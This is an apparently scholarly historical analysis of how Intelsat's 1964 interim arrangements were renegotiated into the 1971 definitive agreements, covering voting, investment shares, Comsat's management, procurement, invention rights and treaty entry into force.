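The Swiss delegation thought the agency arrangement was the problem. Neither Intelsat nor the other signatories were parties to the contracts Comsat signed, so they could enforce their rights only through Comsat. The delegation complained that governments in practice had to depend on a private company subject to American law. The question of who held patents and data had caused similar trouble. The Swiss also doubted that contractors preferred the joint venture, because governments are immune from suit in foreign courts and nobody could sue all the members together. They proposed copying the World Bank, which owns property, signs contracts and can appear in court under its own name.

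The Swiss conceded that it made no practical difference to the members' ownership whether they held the assets directly or through an organisation. That seems right financially, but the choice affected who could act for the owners. An organisation with its own legal existence could sign its own contracts and, later, hire its own staff. A substantial majority of the Interim Committee had already recommended this form.

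The American delegation lost the argument, and the 1971 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series made Intelsat a legal person. On 12 February 1973 it took over everything the signatories had owned together, along with their joint debts and contracts. Each signatory then held a financial interest in the organisation equal to its investment share of the net value of the assets. The treaty dealt with part of the tax problem by exempting Intelsat from national income tax in every member country. It also required the United States to exempt the foreign signatories, but not Comsat, from tax on what they earned there from Intelsat.

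Signatories could no longer decline extra contributions. Each had to pay its share of whatever capital the Board of Governors called for, up to a ceiling of $500 million for all signatories combined. The ceiling applied to the capital they had paid in, minus what Intelsat had repaid them, plus what it had committed under contracts. It therefore limited how much they had at stake at any one time, and Intelsat could spend far more than $500 million over the years as it repaid older investments.

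### How investment shares followed use

The 1964 interim terms based a signatory's quota on a forecast of its traffic, while the definitive agreements based its investment share on its actual bills. Intelsat calculated each signatory's average daily charge over the previous six months, counting only the days for which it owed charges. The signatory's share was its percentage of the total of these averages for all signatories. If a signatory had owed charges for fewer than ninety days, Intelsat ignored them. The minimum share was 0.05 percent, even for a member that did not use the satellites.

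Intelsat recalculated the shares every year on 1 March, and also when a member joined or left. After each calculation, members whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen. The price was the change in the share multiplied by the net value of Intelsat's assets, roughly their original cost minus depreciation and debts.

Suppose a member pays $2,000 a day in charges and all the signatories together pay $100,000. Its share is 2 percent. The next year its use doubles, everyone else's stays the same, and Intelsat's assets have a net value of $300 million.

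| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The member's daily charges | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| All signatories' daily charges | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| The member's investment share | 2.00% | 3.92% |
| Value of its stake | $6.00 million | $11.76 million |

The member's share rises from 2 to 3.92 percent, and it pays $5.76 million for the extra 1.92 points. The share does not quite double because the member's own growth also raises the total. A larger member that still pays $40,000 a day drops from 40 to 39.2 percent and receives about $2.35 million. From then on, the growing member pays 3.92 percent of any new capital and receives 3.92 percent of repayments and returns. If every member's use had doubled, no share would have changed and no one would have paid for an adjustment.

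The shares were to be adjusted yearly because members' use of the system had moved away from their quotas since 1964. According to a paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), this happened as the system grew, and members had to transfer ever larger sums to one another through the charges. Adjusting the shares would keep those transfers small.

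Most delegations that spoke accepted a link between investment and use, but several disliked the details. Australia objected that a country's share could rise "merely by the accident of traffic incidence in some other part of the world", and that many governments would have to approve the extra spending each time. Australia and New Zealand wanted to reset the shares every three years. Malaysia wanted any country to be able to take a smaller share than its use entitled it to. The final text kept the annual calculation but met some of these objections. A signatory could ask to avoid an increase, but not to go below the share it already held, and Intelsat granted the request as far as other signatories were willing to take up the difference.

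Canada wanted to leave domestic traffic out. Its delegate recalled that counting it in 1964 would have entitled the United States and Canada to about 99 percent of the investment. This seems to conflict with Forethought's statement that long domestic calls did count towards the 1964 quotas, unless the negotiators counted only calls to places such as Hawaii. Under the compromise in the 1971 text, all domestic use counted towards ownership, but only some of it counted towards votes.

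Kuwait made the most radical proposal. It wanted to divide 40 percent of the shares equally among all members and the other 60 percent by use. It argued that fewer than ten countries would otherwise control more than two-thirds of the organisation. Its own table shows that it would have taken the eleven largest users to reach two-thirds, but that was still a high concentration. Under Kuwait's formula the British share would have fallen from 10.3 to 6.8 percent, and Kuwait's own would have risen from 0.5 to 0.92 percent. The conference rejected the equal portion, and the only trace of it in the final rules is the minimum share of 0.05 percent.

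### The American share

The 1971 agreements do not specify the American share. Comsat had to work out each signatory's first share from the latest charges and notify the signatories within three days of the treaty's entry into force.

Kuwait's table gives the best indication from the negotiations of the United States' investment share in 1973. It puts the share at 31.6 percent, based on forecast international traffic for 1970. The real share may well have been higher, because investment shares also counted domestic use, such as calls between the mainland and Hawaii, and American officials had expected to stay above a third for some years. But it was very probably lower than Comsat's last quota, which the dilution rules alone could not have reduced below 50.63 percent.

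Comsat started with 61 percent of Intelsat. By 1996 it held 19 percent, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This was still the largest single share.

Other members paid Comsat book value for each percentage point of ownership it lost, so if the assets had a net value of $300 million, Comsat received $3 million per point. Its share of future capital calls fell too. For a company that wanted its money back, this was a tolerable way to reduce its stake, though the price included nothing for the influence that came with the shares.

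### Buying out members that did not join

The new treaty could replace the old one without every member's consent, so the negotiators had to decide what to do about signatories that stayed out. The 1964 treaty provided that any permanent arrangement would "safeguard the investment" of the original signatories but did not explain how. The American paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference records also relied on ordinary partnership law, under which a partner may refuse to continue under new terms and is then entitled to its share of the business's value.

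Article 19 of the new Operating Agreement set out a procedure for this. Within three months of the treaty's entry into force, the Board had to multiply the departing signatory's final quota by the net value of the assets and subtract anything the signatory owed. If the assets had a net value of $300 million, a signatory with a 0.7 percent quota would have been offered $2.1 million before deductions. If the signatory accepted, Intelsat had ninety days to pay, with interest from the date the treaty took effect. If the two sides still disagreed after a year, Intelsat had to set the money aside. It also had to go to arbitration if the signatory asked and both sides could agree on a tribunal.

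Under the formula, the signatory got its investment back but had no claim on later profits. It remained liable for its share of old obligations and kept rights it had already acquired, such as the use of inventions.

The buy-out was probably more important as a guarantee than as a payment, though it is unclear how many signatories needed it. By 12 December 1972, 54 of the 80 member governments had approved the treaty, exactly the number required. The other 26 had sixty days to approve it before it took effect, and those that had signed could ask to apply it provisionally for up to two years while they finished approving it.

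A member that joined and later left had less favourable terms, because Intelsat could repay it over the same period as it repaid everyone else's capital. The Republic of China gave notice in September 1976 and withdrew that December, according to the United Nations text of the treaty. Those terms were still better than the 1964 treaty's, which set out what a departing member owed and provided no refund.

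### Replacing the manager

The 1971 agreements phased out Comsat's management over six years. At first, Comsat remained manager under its 1964 terms, except that it now answered to the Board of Governors.

The Board then had to appoint a Secretary General, who took over the administrative half of the job, including the accounts, budgets, calculation of investment shares, approval of standard earth stations and arrangements for meetings. The Secretary General was also Intelsat's legal representative, but had no authority over Comsat, as the treaty expressly ruled out a "supervisory role". The Secretary General could attend Comsat's major contract negotiations only as an observer.

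Comsat kept the technical half under a management services contract. It continued to advise on new satellites, evaluate bids, negotiate the contracts, arrange launches and run the control centre. Intelsat reimbursed Comsat's costs and paid it a fixed annual fee. The important difference from 1964 was that the contract was set to end in February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect.

The changeover was slower than the timetable suggests. The Board did not instruct the Secretary General to sign the contract and take over the remaining administrative work until its tenth meeting, in 1974, according to the company's magazine, COMSAT (1974). Because the end date did not move, the delay shortened the contract to at most about five years.

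Meanwhile the Board had to study how to run Intelsat permanently, with reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. It had four years to make recommendations, and the Assembly of Parties had another year to adopt a structure. A Director General had to replace the Secretary General by the end of 1976. Unlike the Secretary General, the Director General would supervise Comsat for about the last two years of its contract, and would be in full charge of Intelsat's own executive staff by February 1979.

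The treaty required the Director General to contract out technical and operational functions "to the maximum extent practicable". Comsat could therefore go on working for Intelsat as a contractor after 1979 if it was competent and its price was reasonable, but it was no longer guaranteed the job.

Comsat was also preparing for a future outside Intelsat. In 1973 it set up a subsidiary, Comsat General, for its American domestic satellites, as the Federal Communications Commission had ordered. It also gave Comsat General a satellite service for the US Navy and merchant shipping.

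### Who won the contracts

Members expected to gain industrial work from Intelsat as well as telephone circuits, and the two agreements had different rules for sharing out that work. Under the 1964 treaty, the Committee and Comsat were to buy the best equipment at the best price. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, they were to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. They were to do the same with major subcontracts as far as they could without weakening the main contractor's responsibility.

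The quota rule only broke ties between bids. Under the original quotas, it would have directed about 30 percent of the work to Western Europe, but only if European firms could match the American bids, and it entitled American firms to 61 percent.

The 1971 treaty dropped the quotas. Intelsat had to invite bids openly from all countries and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery. If several bids were equally good, it had to award the contract in a way that would encourage worldwide competition. The Board could skip the open tender for contracts of up to $50,000, emergencies, local administrative purchases and cases with only one or very few suppliers. For contracts above $500,000, the Board now had to approve the invitation to bid as well as the award.

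In theory the new tie-break could help a newcomer from Europe or Japan, since another capable supplier would increase competition. But it guaranteed nobody a share of the contracts, and a country with a weak space industry could expect less work than before.

American companies won every main satellite contract in these years:

| Year | Satellites | Main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Early Bird | Hughes |
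| 1965 | Intelsat II | Hughes |
| 1966 | Intelsat III | TRW |
| 1968 | Intelsat IV | Hughes |
| 1973 | Three improved versions of Intelsat IV | Hughes |

The $72 million contract of 1973 is weak evidence about the open-tender rule. According to a later issue of the magazine, COMSAT (1973), the new Board approved it at its first meeting that March, so most of the preparation must have taken place under the old rules. The satellites were also developed from a Hughes design.

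European firms gained mainly as subcontractors. According to COMSAT (1969), the 1968 contract for four Intelsat IV satellites and a prototype provided for "extensive foreign participation in the subcontracts". COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history mentions this provision but doesn't give the value of the work, so it is hard to judge how extensive the participation was. Intelsat also paid for a tracking and control station at Fucino in Italy, one of four in the system. By the end of the interim period, European firms had a foothold in building satellites, but none had been the main contractor for an Intelsat satellite.

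### Rights to inventions

A country could also benefit from work done by other countries' firms. Under the 1964 Special Agreement, contracts normally had to require the contractor to disclose to the Committee any invention or technical data that came directly from the work. Every signatory, and any company in its country, could then use the invention without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own space segment. If the contractor had included technology it already owned, the others could use that too where they needed it, on "fair and reasonable terms".

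This gave a French or Japanese firm competing for Intelsat work the right to use what Hughes had learned at Intelsat's expense, but not to use that knowledge free of charge in an earth station or a television set.

The 1971 Operating Agreement widened the permitted uses of the inventions. Signatories and companies in member countries could use them free of charge in earth stations that worked with Intelsat's satellites, which helped the many members that were building stations. They could also use the inventions for any other purpose if they agreed fair terms with the owner. The contractor normally kept ownership, which the 1964 text had left open, and Intelsat took only the rights its members needed. The Board could allow exceptions if insisting on these terms would harm Intelsat.

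Members could learn a great deal about building satellites through Intelsat but almost nothing about launching them. The 1964 agreement's rules on sharing inventions excluded those connected with launchers and launching. The 1971 agreement dropped that exclusion, but Intelsat had bought its launches from NASA as a service and still did not pay for rocket development, so it had little rocket technology to share.

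## What the 1964 agreement promised about its own replacement

By 1973 the partners had an organisation that owned its satellites, an end date for Comsat's management and wider rights to use inventions, none of which the 1964 treaty had promised. The treaty had promised only a process for replacing itself, in a single article of three paragraphs. Forethought's proposal for AGI borrows Intelsat's use of provisional terms with a promised renegotiation, so it matters how much of the 1964 promise the partners could have insisted on.

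### The report and the conference

Article IX of the 1964 agreement, in the UK Foreign Office text, required the Interim Committee to send every member government a report recommending the "definitive arrangements" that would supersede the interim ones. The report was due within a year of the global system starting to operate, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, which both governments and telecommunications bodies could attend. The governments undertook to "seek to ensure" that the new terms were established as early as practicable, "with a view to their entry into force by 1st January 1970".

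The fixed date for the report mattered because Intelsat did not complete global coverage until July 1969, and the Committee could otherwise have waited until July 1970 to report. In October 1967 the United States sent the Committee an outline of new terms and asked it to begin work as early as possible. The conference opened on 24 February 1969, within three months of the last date allowed for the report.

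The report also had to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The partners needed this clause because recommendations on the permanent arrangements were not among the fourteen matters that required extra votes, so Comsat could have passed them with its own majority. The clause ensured that every government would still see the views of outvoted members.

The Committee complied by grading the support for each view, from "unanimous" through "substantial majority" and "majority" down to "support" and "proposal". American officials later annotated their draft treaty with these grades. Beside the clause that kept Comsat as manager, they cited only passages graded "support" or "proposal".

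Article IX required the report to consider, among other options, continuing the interim arrangements permanently or setting up a permanent international organisation with a General Conference and its own administrative and technical staff. The American outline of 1967 stayed close to the interim arrangements, with a joint venture managed by Comsat and a new assembly of members. The 1973 arrangements were much nearer to a full international organisation, although Intelsat still had to contract out as much technical work as it could. Either result would have satisfied Article IX, which entitled the partners to a serious discussion of the alternatives but did not guarantee them a different organisation.

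### Four conditions on any new terms

Article IX set four conditions for the new arrangements, whatever form they took. Their aims had to agree with the principles in the treaty's preamble. They had to be open to every ITU member, protect the signatories' investment, and give every member government "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy".

The principles in the preamble mostly concerned service, calling for a single, efficient and economical global system that all countries could use without discrimination. Any country that wished to invest could also help design, build and own it. These principles would have ruled out a system reserved for rich countries, but they did not cover how members would divide votes or who would manage the satellites.

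The condition on ITU membership protected outsiders more than partners, because it prevented existing members from closing the organisation to countries such as the Soviet Union, which had stayed out in 1964. The 1971 treaty kept this openness and provided that no member would have to leave Intelsat because its ITU status changed.

Protecting investment helped everyone who had paid in, but Comsat most, because it had paid the most. For a small partner, the practical result was the buy-out formula for signatories that did not join the new organisation.

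The condition on general policy is the only one that the interim arrangements probably failed to meet. When the Committee met in December 1972, the seventeen members present represented only 45 of the 83 signatories, according to the company's magazine, COMSAT. Continuing the interim terms unchanged would have been hard to reconcile with the condition, which may be why even the American outline added an assembly. But the condition was easy to meet, because a government has an opportunity to contribute to general policy even if it can speak and vote only once every two years, in a body with little power over the business.

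The conditions did not address the partners' main concerns, which were the American majority and veto, Comsat's position as manager, and the distribution of contracts. The partners had to bargain for any change to these.

### What the treaty left out

Article XV kept the 1964 agreement in force until the definitive arrangements took effect, and the treaty had no expiry date. If the members never agreed on new terms, Comsat would go on managing the satellites and casting a majority of the votes, so the United States would lose nothing immediately. A fixed end date would have put the United States under pressure to settle, because its majority would have ended along with the other members' rights.

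The benefit continued to the end. At the same December 1972 meeting, the Committee authorised Comsat to open negotiations with Hughes Aircraft for three more satellites, although the Committee's own successor was due to take over within two months.

Article IX also did not specify how the conference would vote, how many governments had to approve the result, or what would happen if the conference failed. The treaty had no amendment procedure. Amending the Special Agreement, the commercial contract, required a recommendation from the Committee and approval by two-thirds of the signatories. But Comsat could block the recommendation, and no amendment could increase a signatory's financial obligations without its consent.

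American officials noticed the gap in November 1968. Requiring every member to approve the new treaty would have settled any legal doubt, but it would also have let a single government block it. So they planned to have the conference adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, and to include a rule bringing the treaty into force once enough members had accepted it. They recognised that a government that objected at every stage could argue that it had never agreed to be bound. They had legal counterarguments, but they thought it safer to accommodate dissenters, seek large majorities and offer a reasonable settlement to any government that stayed out.

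The conference gave the problem to its legal committee. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) lists entry into force, duration, amendment and withdrawal in the committee's terms of reference. According to *Summary Records of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), Chile's representative also wanted the committee to take a view on the transition from the interim terms.

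### Did delay help the United States?

The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years and six weeks after the target date. That target may never have been realistic, given how slowly some parliaments worked. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Belgium passed its law approving the 1964 agreements on 26 May 1969, three months after the conference to replace them had opened. Until then Belgium had applied them provisionally.

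The United States had more control under the interim terms than it would have had under any replacement, but there is little sign that it sought delay, and it proposed a closing date before the conference opened. In a January 1969 note, the European members objected to any deadline meant to force a conclusion. They agreed that the negotiations should be as short as was reasonable, but they wanted time for adequate discussion. They also wanted the conference to decide by consensus, at least at first, and pointed out that the interim arrangements would stay in force until the members agreed.

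The governments that Article XV put at a disadvantage were the ones resisting a deadline. They may only have wanted a careful text, but resisting also makes sense if they still expected, as they had in 1964, to be stronger later. Waiting left the partners with less control in the meantime but could get them better permanent terms. The United States, by contrast, could expect to do better by settling early. Article XV certainly strengthened the American position if talks broke down, but it is less clear that each additional year of talks strengthened it too.

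### What a dissatisfied partner could do

A government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice under Article XI. Its signatory had to pay what it already owed, plus a sum to cover future costs of contracts signed before the notice. If the signatory and the Committee could not agree on that sum within three months, the Committee decided it. This was one of the matters on which Comsat needed 12.5 votes from other members, and they could not set the sum without Comsat.

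The treaty provided no refund to a government that left, although a government could leave by transferring its rights and obligations to another one if the Committee approved. Otherwise the remaining members divided the departing member's quota in proportion to their own, which made the United States stronger. If West Germany, with its original quota of 6.1 percent, had left without a transfer after the signatories had paid in the whole $200 million, it would have given up a stake that had cost it $12.2 million, and the American quota would have risen from 61 to about 65 percent.

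A country that withdrew would have lost its share of ownership, but it could probably have remained a customer, because earth stations outside the membership could apply to use the satellites. This made withdrawal less dangerous for the country, but also less of a threat to Comsat.

A joint departure would have been more serious. If all fifteen Western European signatories had left while Intelsat had only its original members, the American quota would have risen to 87.8 percent, leaving 12.2 percent for Canada, Australia and Japan. Comsat needed 12.5 votes from other members to set the charge for using the satellites or to approve its own pay, so the Committee could not have done either. A few small newcomers would have ended that deadlock, but even if they had held 2.2 percent before the Europeans left, Comsat would have needed about five-sixths of the remaining partners' votes. No European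 plan to leave together is known, but the arithmetic suggests that acting together gave the Europeans a much better threat than Article XI gave any one of them.

The Special Agreement also provided for arbitration, under a separate agreement that opened for signature in June 1965. A tribunal could decide whether an act or failure to act by the Committee or a signatory complied with the 1964 agreements. Only signatories and the Committee could be parties. If the Committee had never written its report, a foreign telephone administration could probably have taken the Committee to arbitration. The administration could not have brought a case if the United States government had refused to convene the conference, because that duty belonged to the government and the American signatory was Comsat. Nobody had used the procedure by January 1969.

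### How the new treaty could take effect

The 1964 treaty had no rule for when its replacement would take effect. Article XX of the 1971 *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* supplied one. The new treaty would take effect sixty days after two-thirds of the interim members had given final approval, provided that those members held two-thirds of the quotas and their signatories had signed the Operating Agreement. It could not take effect less than eight months or more than eighteen months after it opened for signature.

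With eighty interim members, the rule on numbers required 54 approvals, so any 27 governments could block the treaty by withholding approval, however small their quotas. The United States could block it alone because admitting new members could not take its quota below half, which left the other members together short of the required two-thirds of quotas.

No other government could block the treaty alone, and neither could Western Europe as a group. Blocking it took more than 33.3 percent of the quotas, and Western Europe's combined quota was never more than 30.5 percent. An American draft of February 1969 had required approval by members holding 80 percent of the quotas. Under that rule a united Western Europe could also have blocked the treaty, because it held about 25 percent even at full dilution. When the negotiators lowered the figure to two-thirds, they left the United States as the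 only member that could block the treaty alone.

Article XV made the veto powerful because it would have kept the interim terms in force if the United States had refused to approve the 1971 treaty, or if too few governments had approved it in time. After eighteen months without enough approvals, the treaty could no longer have entered into force under its own terms, and the members would have had to agree on an extension or start again. The deadline therefore put most of the pressure on governments that wanted the new terms and had slow approval procedures.

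| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1971 | The treaty opens for signature |
| 20 April 1972 | Earliest date on which it could take effect |
| 14 December 1972 | Jamaica gives the 54th approval |
| 22 December 1972 | Last day on which the 54th approval could have come |
| 12 February 1973 | The treaty takes effect |
| 20 February 1973 | The eighteen months end |

The treaty took effect eight days before its deadline. COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history dates Jamaica's approval to 12 December 1972, but the official record in the United Nations Treaty Series and COMSAT's own magazine both give 14 December. The later date must be right, because the treaty took effect sixty days after that approval, on 12 February.

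At least six governments approved the treaty in the week that ended with Jamaica's approval. If Jamaica had delayed, another government would still have provided the 54th approval in time. Sri Lanka, which had joined the interim arrangements as Ceylon, approved on 15 December, and Algeria, Brazil and Austria followed by the 22nd.

The delay came from the number of governments required, 54, rather than the share of quotas. Once the United States had approved the treaty, the other governments had to supply at most about 16 percent of the quotas. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands did not ratify until mid-1973. They had asked to apply the treaty provisionally, but that did not count towards the 54.

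Contemporaries do not seem to have treated the 54th approval as a narrow escape. On 15 December, President Nixon (1972), in *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications*, called it "an historic milestone in international communications" and did not mention the deadline. The report in Comsat's magazine noted instead that the new agreements would take effect eight and a half years after the interim ones.

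### Changing the terms after 1973

The definitive arrangements did not provide for another renegotiation, and the Belgian paper describes their duration as unlimited. Members who wanted different terms now had to use the amendment procedure in Article XVII.

The definitive agreements gave member governments more control over the timing of changes than Article IX of the 1964 agreement had. Under Article IX, the United States alone had the duty to convene the conference. After 1973, any government could propose an amendment, and one-third of the members could call a special meeting of the Assembly of Parties to consider it. Otherwise the proposal waited for the next ordinary meeting, normally held every two years.

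The United States also lost its power to block amendments alone, because ratification by 85 percent of the governments was enough, whatever their investment shares. Article XX had no such alternative for bringing the treaty into force, so the United States could have prevented that by itself. The American draft of February 1969 had no such alternative for amendments either, and would have required two-thirds of the governments with 80 percent of the shares for every one.

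The time limit also made amendment harder. An amendment had to take effect within eighteen months of the Assembly's approval, but it took effect only ninety days after members were notified of the last ratification it needed. Governments therefore had about fifteen months to ratify. The 1971 treaty had taken almost sixteen months to collect 54 approvals, so an amendment that needed as many and moved at the same pace would have failed. In August 1995 the Assembly approved an amendment to the paragraph that set this limit, according to *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002), which reprints the treaty.

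### Enforceable duties and goodwill

The 1964 promise was firmest at the start of the process and became weaker as it approached the result.

| Duty under Article IX | Who owed it | Time limit | What a partner could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | Interim Committee | 1 January 1969 | Go to arbitration |
| Convene the conference | United States government | Three months after the report | Protest |
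| Bring new terms into force | All member governments | A target of 1 January 1970 | Protest |
| Meet the four conditions | All member governments | None | Refuse to approve the new treaty |

The fixed dates and the duty to report the full range of opinion made it difficult for Comsat or the American government to quietly block a renegotiation. Missing a date would have been an obvious breach, and every government would have known what the others wanted. Of the four conditions, the protection of investment was the easiest to enforce because the members could calculate the sums involved.

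The outcome depended on American goodwill. Nothing in the 1964 treaty obliged the United States to accept fewer votes or end Comsat's management, and it would have kept both by refusing. It agreed for reasons outside Article IX. Comsat needed foreign earth stations and foreign traffic to make the satellites profitable, and the partners did not have to contribute anything beyond the first $200 million. Partners without comparable leverage could have insisted on the report and the conference, but not on a better agreement.

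## How the definitive arrangements were negotiated

The United States offered to give up its majority before the formal negotiations began. In October 1967, fifteen months before the Interim Committee's report was due, American officials sent the Committee their outline of permanent terms. The outline would have kept the joint venture and Comsat's management, but it would have required two-thirds of the voting power for every decision of substance and limited each member to half of the votes. Comsat, which could carry ordinary business on its own under the 1964 rules, would have needed other members' support for any decision of substance.

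The officials meant to keep a veto instead. They wanted shares to follow use of the satellites, and they expected the American share to stay above a third for several years. The veto would also have protected Comsat's position as manager. To replace Comsat, the governing body would have had to propose the change by two-thirds of the votes, and an assembly would then have had to approve it by a majority of members holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States could have blocked the change at either stage.

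### Preparing for the conference

The other members were slow to answer. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a State Department paper from the autumn of 1968, noted that the Europeans still had no full counter-proposal, partly because they could not agree with each other and partly because each was unsure what it should contain. According to the paper, Britain was an exception and had clearly thought about the subject. France opposed a single global system, with some support from Belgium. Most of the other European governments disliked the French position but did not want to oppose France openly.

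By November the officials doubted that they could keep even the veto. Some argued that the largest investor was entitled to one, at least in the early years, and should not give it up for nothing. Others replied that a veto would alienate the European and Latin American members and discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. Doyle and Miller set the merits aside because they thought the objections would be too strong for a permanent treaty to include an American veto. The practical problem was what to ask for in return for giving it up, and one idea was an assurance that Comsat would stay as manager for a fixed number of years.

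The Interim Committee's report, finished in December 1968, had more than 600 numbered paragraphs and left most of the hard questions open, as American officials had predicted. Many members thought the Committee was the wrong body to settle them. The Committee did agree on part of the structure, unanimously recommending an assembly, a governing body and a management body.

The officials also had to propose voting rules for the conference. The negotiators of 1964 had worked by consensus without taking votes, which seemed unlikely to succeed with 63 countries. Weighted voting would have favoured the United States, but the officials rejected it because they expected the partners to resent it and critics to call it proof that Washington meant to dominate Intelsat. They recommended one vote for each government and a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. The United States would have only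 one vote among more than sixty, though the members could not bring a new treaty into force without the United States.

### Opening positions in 1969

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, five weeks after Richard Nixon became president, and the members took 27 months to agree. Leonard Marks, whom Lyndon Johnson had appointed to lead the American delegation, had thought that one meeting would be enough. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who attended as an observer for Nixon's White House and later became the chief American negotiator, described this as too optimistic.

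Comsat, whose future was in dispute, had a strong voice in the American delegation and helped write the American position on the company's future. According to COMSAT News (1969), the delegates included John Johnson, Comsat's vice president for international affairs, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. One of Comsat's lawyers circulated the delegation's proposed paper on buying out members that stayed outside the new treaty. *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* (English, 1969) summarised that proposed paper the day before the conference opened.

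The American draft still gave the largest member up to half of the votes. It also kept the joint venture and retained Comsat as manager, under fixed-term contracts that the governing body could renew. Assembly decisions would need the support of members holding two-thirds of the shares, so the United States could expect a veto there too.

In October 1968 the European governments had asked for protection against the largest investors' votes. They also wanted large and small members' votes to differ less than their investments did. They wanted an assembly of governments to be the organisation's supreme body, with real power over broad policy. Britain suggested that the assembly should elect some members of the governing body, settle disputes about that body's powers and authorise investment beyond an agreed limit.

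France had suggested that management might be split, with Comsat doing the technical work and an international secretariat carrying out policy and handling the money. Canada wanted the management body to be part of the organisation, but its statement in INTELSAT's *Committee I* (1969), a collection of papers from the committee on structure, accepted that a transition might be necessary and "may be of some length". This left room to bargain over how long Comsat would stay. Britain submitted its own paper on management arrangements, which is listed in INTELSAT's *Assorted Documents, 1968-1969* (1969).

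Canada also wanted Intelsat to have legal personality, as a partnership organised like a corporation. Switzerland's delegation, which favoured the World Bank's form, told the structure committee that Intelsat had 67 members, but that about half of the countries in the ITU had not found it possible to join under the existing terms. The delegation said that bringing them in had to be one of the main purposes of the new arrangements.

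The developing countries did not form a single bloc. Kuwait's plan to divide part of the investment equally would have given small countries more votes as well as larger bills. Malaysia cared more about preserving one global system. Its representative argued that if rich countries launched regional satellites, they would take the profitable traffic and leave poor countries to pay for the rest. This put Malaysia close to the United States on one of the conference's main disputes. Developing countries also had some influence over the agenda, because Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria sat with Britain, Switzerland and the United States in the working group that reorganised the structure committee's programme.

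Japan and Australia already had prominent places in the conference. The *Summary Records of Committee II* show that Australia nominated a Japanese delegate, Ogiso, to chair the legal committee. Harold White of Australia chaired the committee on investment, according to INTELSAT's *Summary Records of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Both countries had helped counterbalance the European bloc in 1964, but neither depended on the United States for its place in the negotiations.

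The first conference ended in March without an agreement and left a Preparatory Committee to continue the work. One session ran from 23 June to 11 July 1969, according to a file title in *Box 002* of The Papers of Clay T. Whitehead. By then William Scranton, a former governor of Pennsylvania, led the American delegation. He had agreed to serve only until the end of the year, and Nixon told him and Washburn that they could certainly finish by then. They did not finish in time, and Washburn took over. The conference soon elected him chairman too, so he led the American side while presiding over the whole negotiation.

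### The Japanese and Australian package

Washburn told Seavey that the breakthrough came when the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a package of solutions to several disputes and the second conference adopted it. Fifteen years later, apparently from memory, he dated this to May 1970, but it was probably March, the month in which COMSAT (1970) places the conference. The conference also created an Intersessional Working Group to turn the points of agreement into treaty text, and the group planned its second meeting for September (COMSAT 1970).

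It made sense to settle the veto and Comsat's management together because the two disputes were linked. If the United States gave up the veto in a separate vote, it could not be sure of getting anything for Comsat. The other members, before accepting several more years of Comsat's management, would want to know that the United States could not use its votes to extend the arrangement indefinitely. Each side could accept a loss on one point if the same document gave it a gain on the other. American officials had thought of this exchange in 1968, but the Europeans found it easier to accept from Japan and Australia than from the United States.

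The package left some issues unsettled. Washburn recalled days and even weeks of argument over the rules for Comsat's handover, because other delegations wanted the new executive staff to take control sooner and disagreed about its size. The rules for separate regional satellites also took weeks, and in January 1971 the American government was still trying to settle what one draft article on them meant.

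The American delegation first had to settle its own disagreements. Washburn said its members resolved almost all of them through long discussions. When they could not, they went to U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary of state for political affairs, and once to the White House. John Johnson fought hard for Comsat but moved on when he lost a point. Comsat's chairman, General James McCormack, seemed to Washburn to take the outcome more personally, as a defeat for the company.

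The final conference met in April and May 1971. By 20 May, delegates had settled the remaining issues with a second, smaller compromise, which Washburn called the "mini-package". Nixon addressed the closing session after the members had approved the text, according to a note in the American Presidency Project. Comsat still had to sign the Operating Agreement. U. Alexis Johnson wrote in his memoirs that until the last moment he was not sure its board would allow it, but Washburn remembered no real doubt. Johnson may have seen more of the company's hesitation, or Washburn may have thought it less serious.

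### Who moved

| Dispute | American position | Other positions | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the governing body | Limit of 50 percent; two-thirds of votes to decide | Europe: the three largest investors together cannot block or impose | Limit of 40 percent; all but three governors can pass a decision |
| Assembly | One body, with decisions weighted by investment | Europe: a supreme body of governments; Australia: a separate conference of governments | Two bodies, with one vote per member in each |
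| Manager | Comsat, on renewable contracts | Canada: a management body inside the organisation; France: Comsat and a secretariat | Comsat does the technical work until 1979, then hands over to Intelsat's own executive |
| Legal status | Joint venture | Canada and Switzerland: legal personality | Legal personality |

The United States conceded the most on voting. It gave up the veto and accepted a lower cap on its votes. The Europeans got the protection they had asked for in 1968, and because the American surplus votes were divided equally, their votes also differed less than their investments did.

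The assembly structure was also a compromise. In 1968 American officials leaned towards a single assembly in which each country's delegation could represent both its government and its telephone administration. Australia wanted a separate conference of governments to consider broad policy and treaty amendments, and the final structure came closer to that. The Assembly of Parties took those two functions, and the Meeting of Signatories dealt with charges and capital. Britain had proposed that the members as a whole should authorise investment above a limit, and the Meeting's power over the capital ceiling preserved that idea. The Europeans did not get an assembly with real control over the Board.

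Both sides compromised on management. For the transition, the settlement resembled the French idea of dividing the work between Comsat and a secretariat. After that, it followed Canada's idea of a management body inside the organisation. The United States accepted a fixed end to Comsat's contract. In exchange, the other members accepted a six-year wait and agreed that Intelsat should keep contracting out as much technical work as practicable.

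The United States gave way on the main point about legal personality. Once Intelsat was going to have its own Director General and staff, it made little sense to set it up as a joint venture that could not employ them. The American position on legal personality therefore became harder to defend as the American position on Comsat weakened.

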